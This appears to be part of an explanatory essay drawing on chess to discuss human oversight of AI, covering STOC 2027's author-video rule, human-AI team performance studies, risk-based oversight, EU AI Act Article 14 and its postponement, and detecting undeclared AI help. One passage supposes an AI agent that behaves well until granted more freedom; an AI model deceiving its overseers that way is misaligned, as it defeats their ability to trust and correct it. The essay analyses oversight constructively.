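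A correct proof doesn't show that its author understands it. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), from the organisers of a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC therefore requires a video in which an author explains the work. The year before, it had offered authors an optional AI review of their mathematical rigour, which it didn't show to the committee choosing the papers. The video tests the author's understanding, much as a tournament game tests a player rather than their prepared openings. But the video is a weaker test because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote. Unexpected questions would be harder to prepare for.

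### Approving every decision

In chess, a human who overrides an engine improves the result only if they can tell when the engine is wrong, and that gets harder as engines improve. King draws the same lesson from centaur chess and supports it with a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. These shortfalls were most common in decision tasks. Working together helped more when the people were better than the AI on their own.

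Doctors may make better decisions with an AI system than without it, even though the system would have done better alone. An organisation can easily mistake the doctors' improvement for evidence that they improve the system's decisions. Ciancarini and Pareschi recommend comparing the human alone, the machine alone and the two together wherever possible. Organisations that require human approval could do the same by recording what would have happened without it.

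Chess understates how useful human approval of AI decisions can be when some mistakes are far worse than others. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 10 would do serious harm. A human reviewer stops two of the harmful ones and wrongly stops 100 good ones. If all mistakes are equally bad, as is roughly true in chess, the reviewer does much more harm than good. But if a harmful decision does 100 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a good one, the reviewer prevents 200 units of harm and causes 100, so even a poor reviewer can be worth having.

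But that reviewer would have to stay alert through thousands of decisions that need no correction. At one minute each, 10,000 decisions take about 167 hours. In the same time, the reviewer could spend 50 minutes on each of the 200 riskiest decisions. This would probably catch more errors, if someone can identify the risky decisions in advance without relying on the system under review.

King therefore argues that oversight should be "dynamic rather than uniform". An AI system's freedom should depend on how well it has performed, how uncertain its results are, whether people can undo its actions and how much harm a mistake would do. A laboratory might let AI choose routine experiments but require a person's approval for dangerous ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes a similar position on AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions.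 Because people can't approve each action, it recommends that they make decisions at set points and loosen the requirements as an agent proves reliable.

The chess evidence supports most of this but also shows a weakness in relying on past performance. People came to trust engines over millions of games with the same rules and the same aim. An AI agent may meet new kinds of tasks every month, and one that misleads people might behave well until it has more freedom. A good record on routine experiments is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave in dangerous ones.

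Human approval also serves purposes that don't arise in chess. The goal in chess is to win, so a human and an engine on the same side always have the same goal. A patient may prefer a less effective treatment with milder side effects, and no amount of medical skill entitles a machine to make that choice. People also want someone to answer for a decision. One reader of Toro's essay reported a doctor's prediction: "The doctor will specialize in taking responsibility." King warns that a nominal approver at the end of an automated process creates only an illusion of accountability. To be accountable in practice, the approver needs enough information, time, authority and competence to intervene.

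### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

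The article doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision, which fits the chess evidence. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. With some exemptions, two competent people must separately confirm such a match before anyone acts on it. Requiring two reviewers makes sense if they can compare the faces themselves, but having two club players approve Stockfish's move would add almost nothing.

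It is much easier to give people the power to override a machine than the ability to use that power well. Knowing that they tend to over-rely on the machine doesn't solve this, because cautious people may reject good advice as readily as bad. Knowing the system's limits is more promising, but those limits change as the system improves, as they did with chess engines. Overseers would therefore need up-to-date evidence about where a system fails, and often only its provider has that evidence.

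Stopping a system takes less skill than any other form of oversight. A person can switch it off for going beyond its permitted tasks without knowing whether its decisions were good. Similarly, chess arbiters penalise a player for carrying a phone, regardless of how good the player's moves were.

No high-risk system has to meet these requirements yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Regulators could use the delay to test whether overseers can recognise bad decisions, for example by inserting known mistakes.

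### Detecting hidden help outside chess

Regan's test for engine use relies on an engine's evaluation of every legal move, a rating for each player and a large set of honest games. Most professional work has no equivalent of any of these. Two good reports on the same subject can differ in nearly every sentence, and an author may write only a few a year.

False alarms would also be common. *STOC 2027 Submissions*, the conference's public list, showed 1,665 papers in November 2026. A detector that wrongly flagged one honest paper in 100 would flag about 17 of them even if nobody had broken a rule. To be as strict as a z-score of 5, it could wrongly flag only one honest paper in 3.5 million, and verifying that rate would require an enormous collection of papers known to be honest. AI use is probably more common among authors than in tournament chess games, so a positive result would more often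 be right, but people who write without AI would become harder to find and to model.

STOC avoids the problem by allowing authors to use AI and asking them to show that they understand their papers. King thinks journals need better ways to detect undeclared AI use, but that detection isn't enough. He wants researchers to link each important claim to the experiment, data or formal deduction behind it, which would let readers check the claim whether a person or an AI produced it.

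The inference works best for repeated, measurable tasks that people sometimes do under supervision. A hospital could compare a doctor's usual readings of scans with those made in a supervised session. A large difference might mean that the doctor was passing on an AI system's answers instead of checking them. As in chess, the difference could also have an innocent cause, such as nerves or an easier set of scans, and the comparison would probably miss someone who relied on AI only occasionally.
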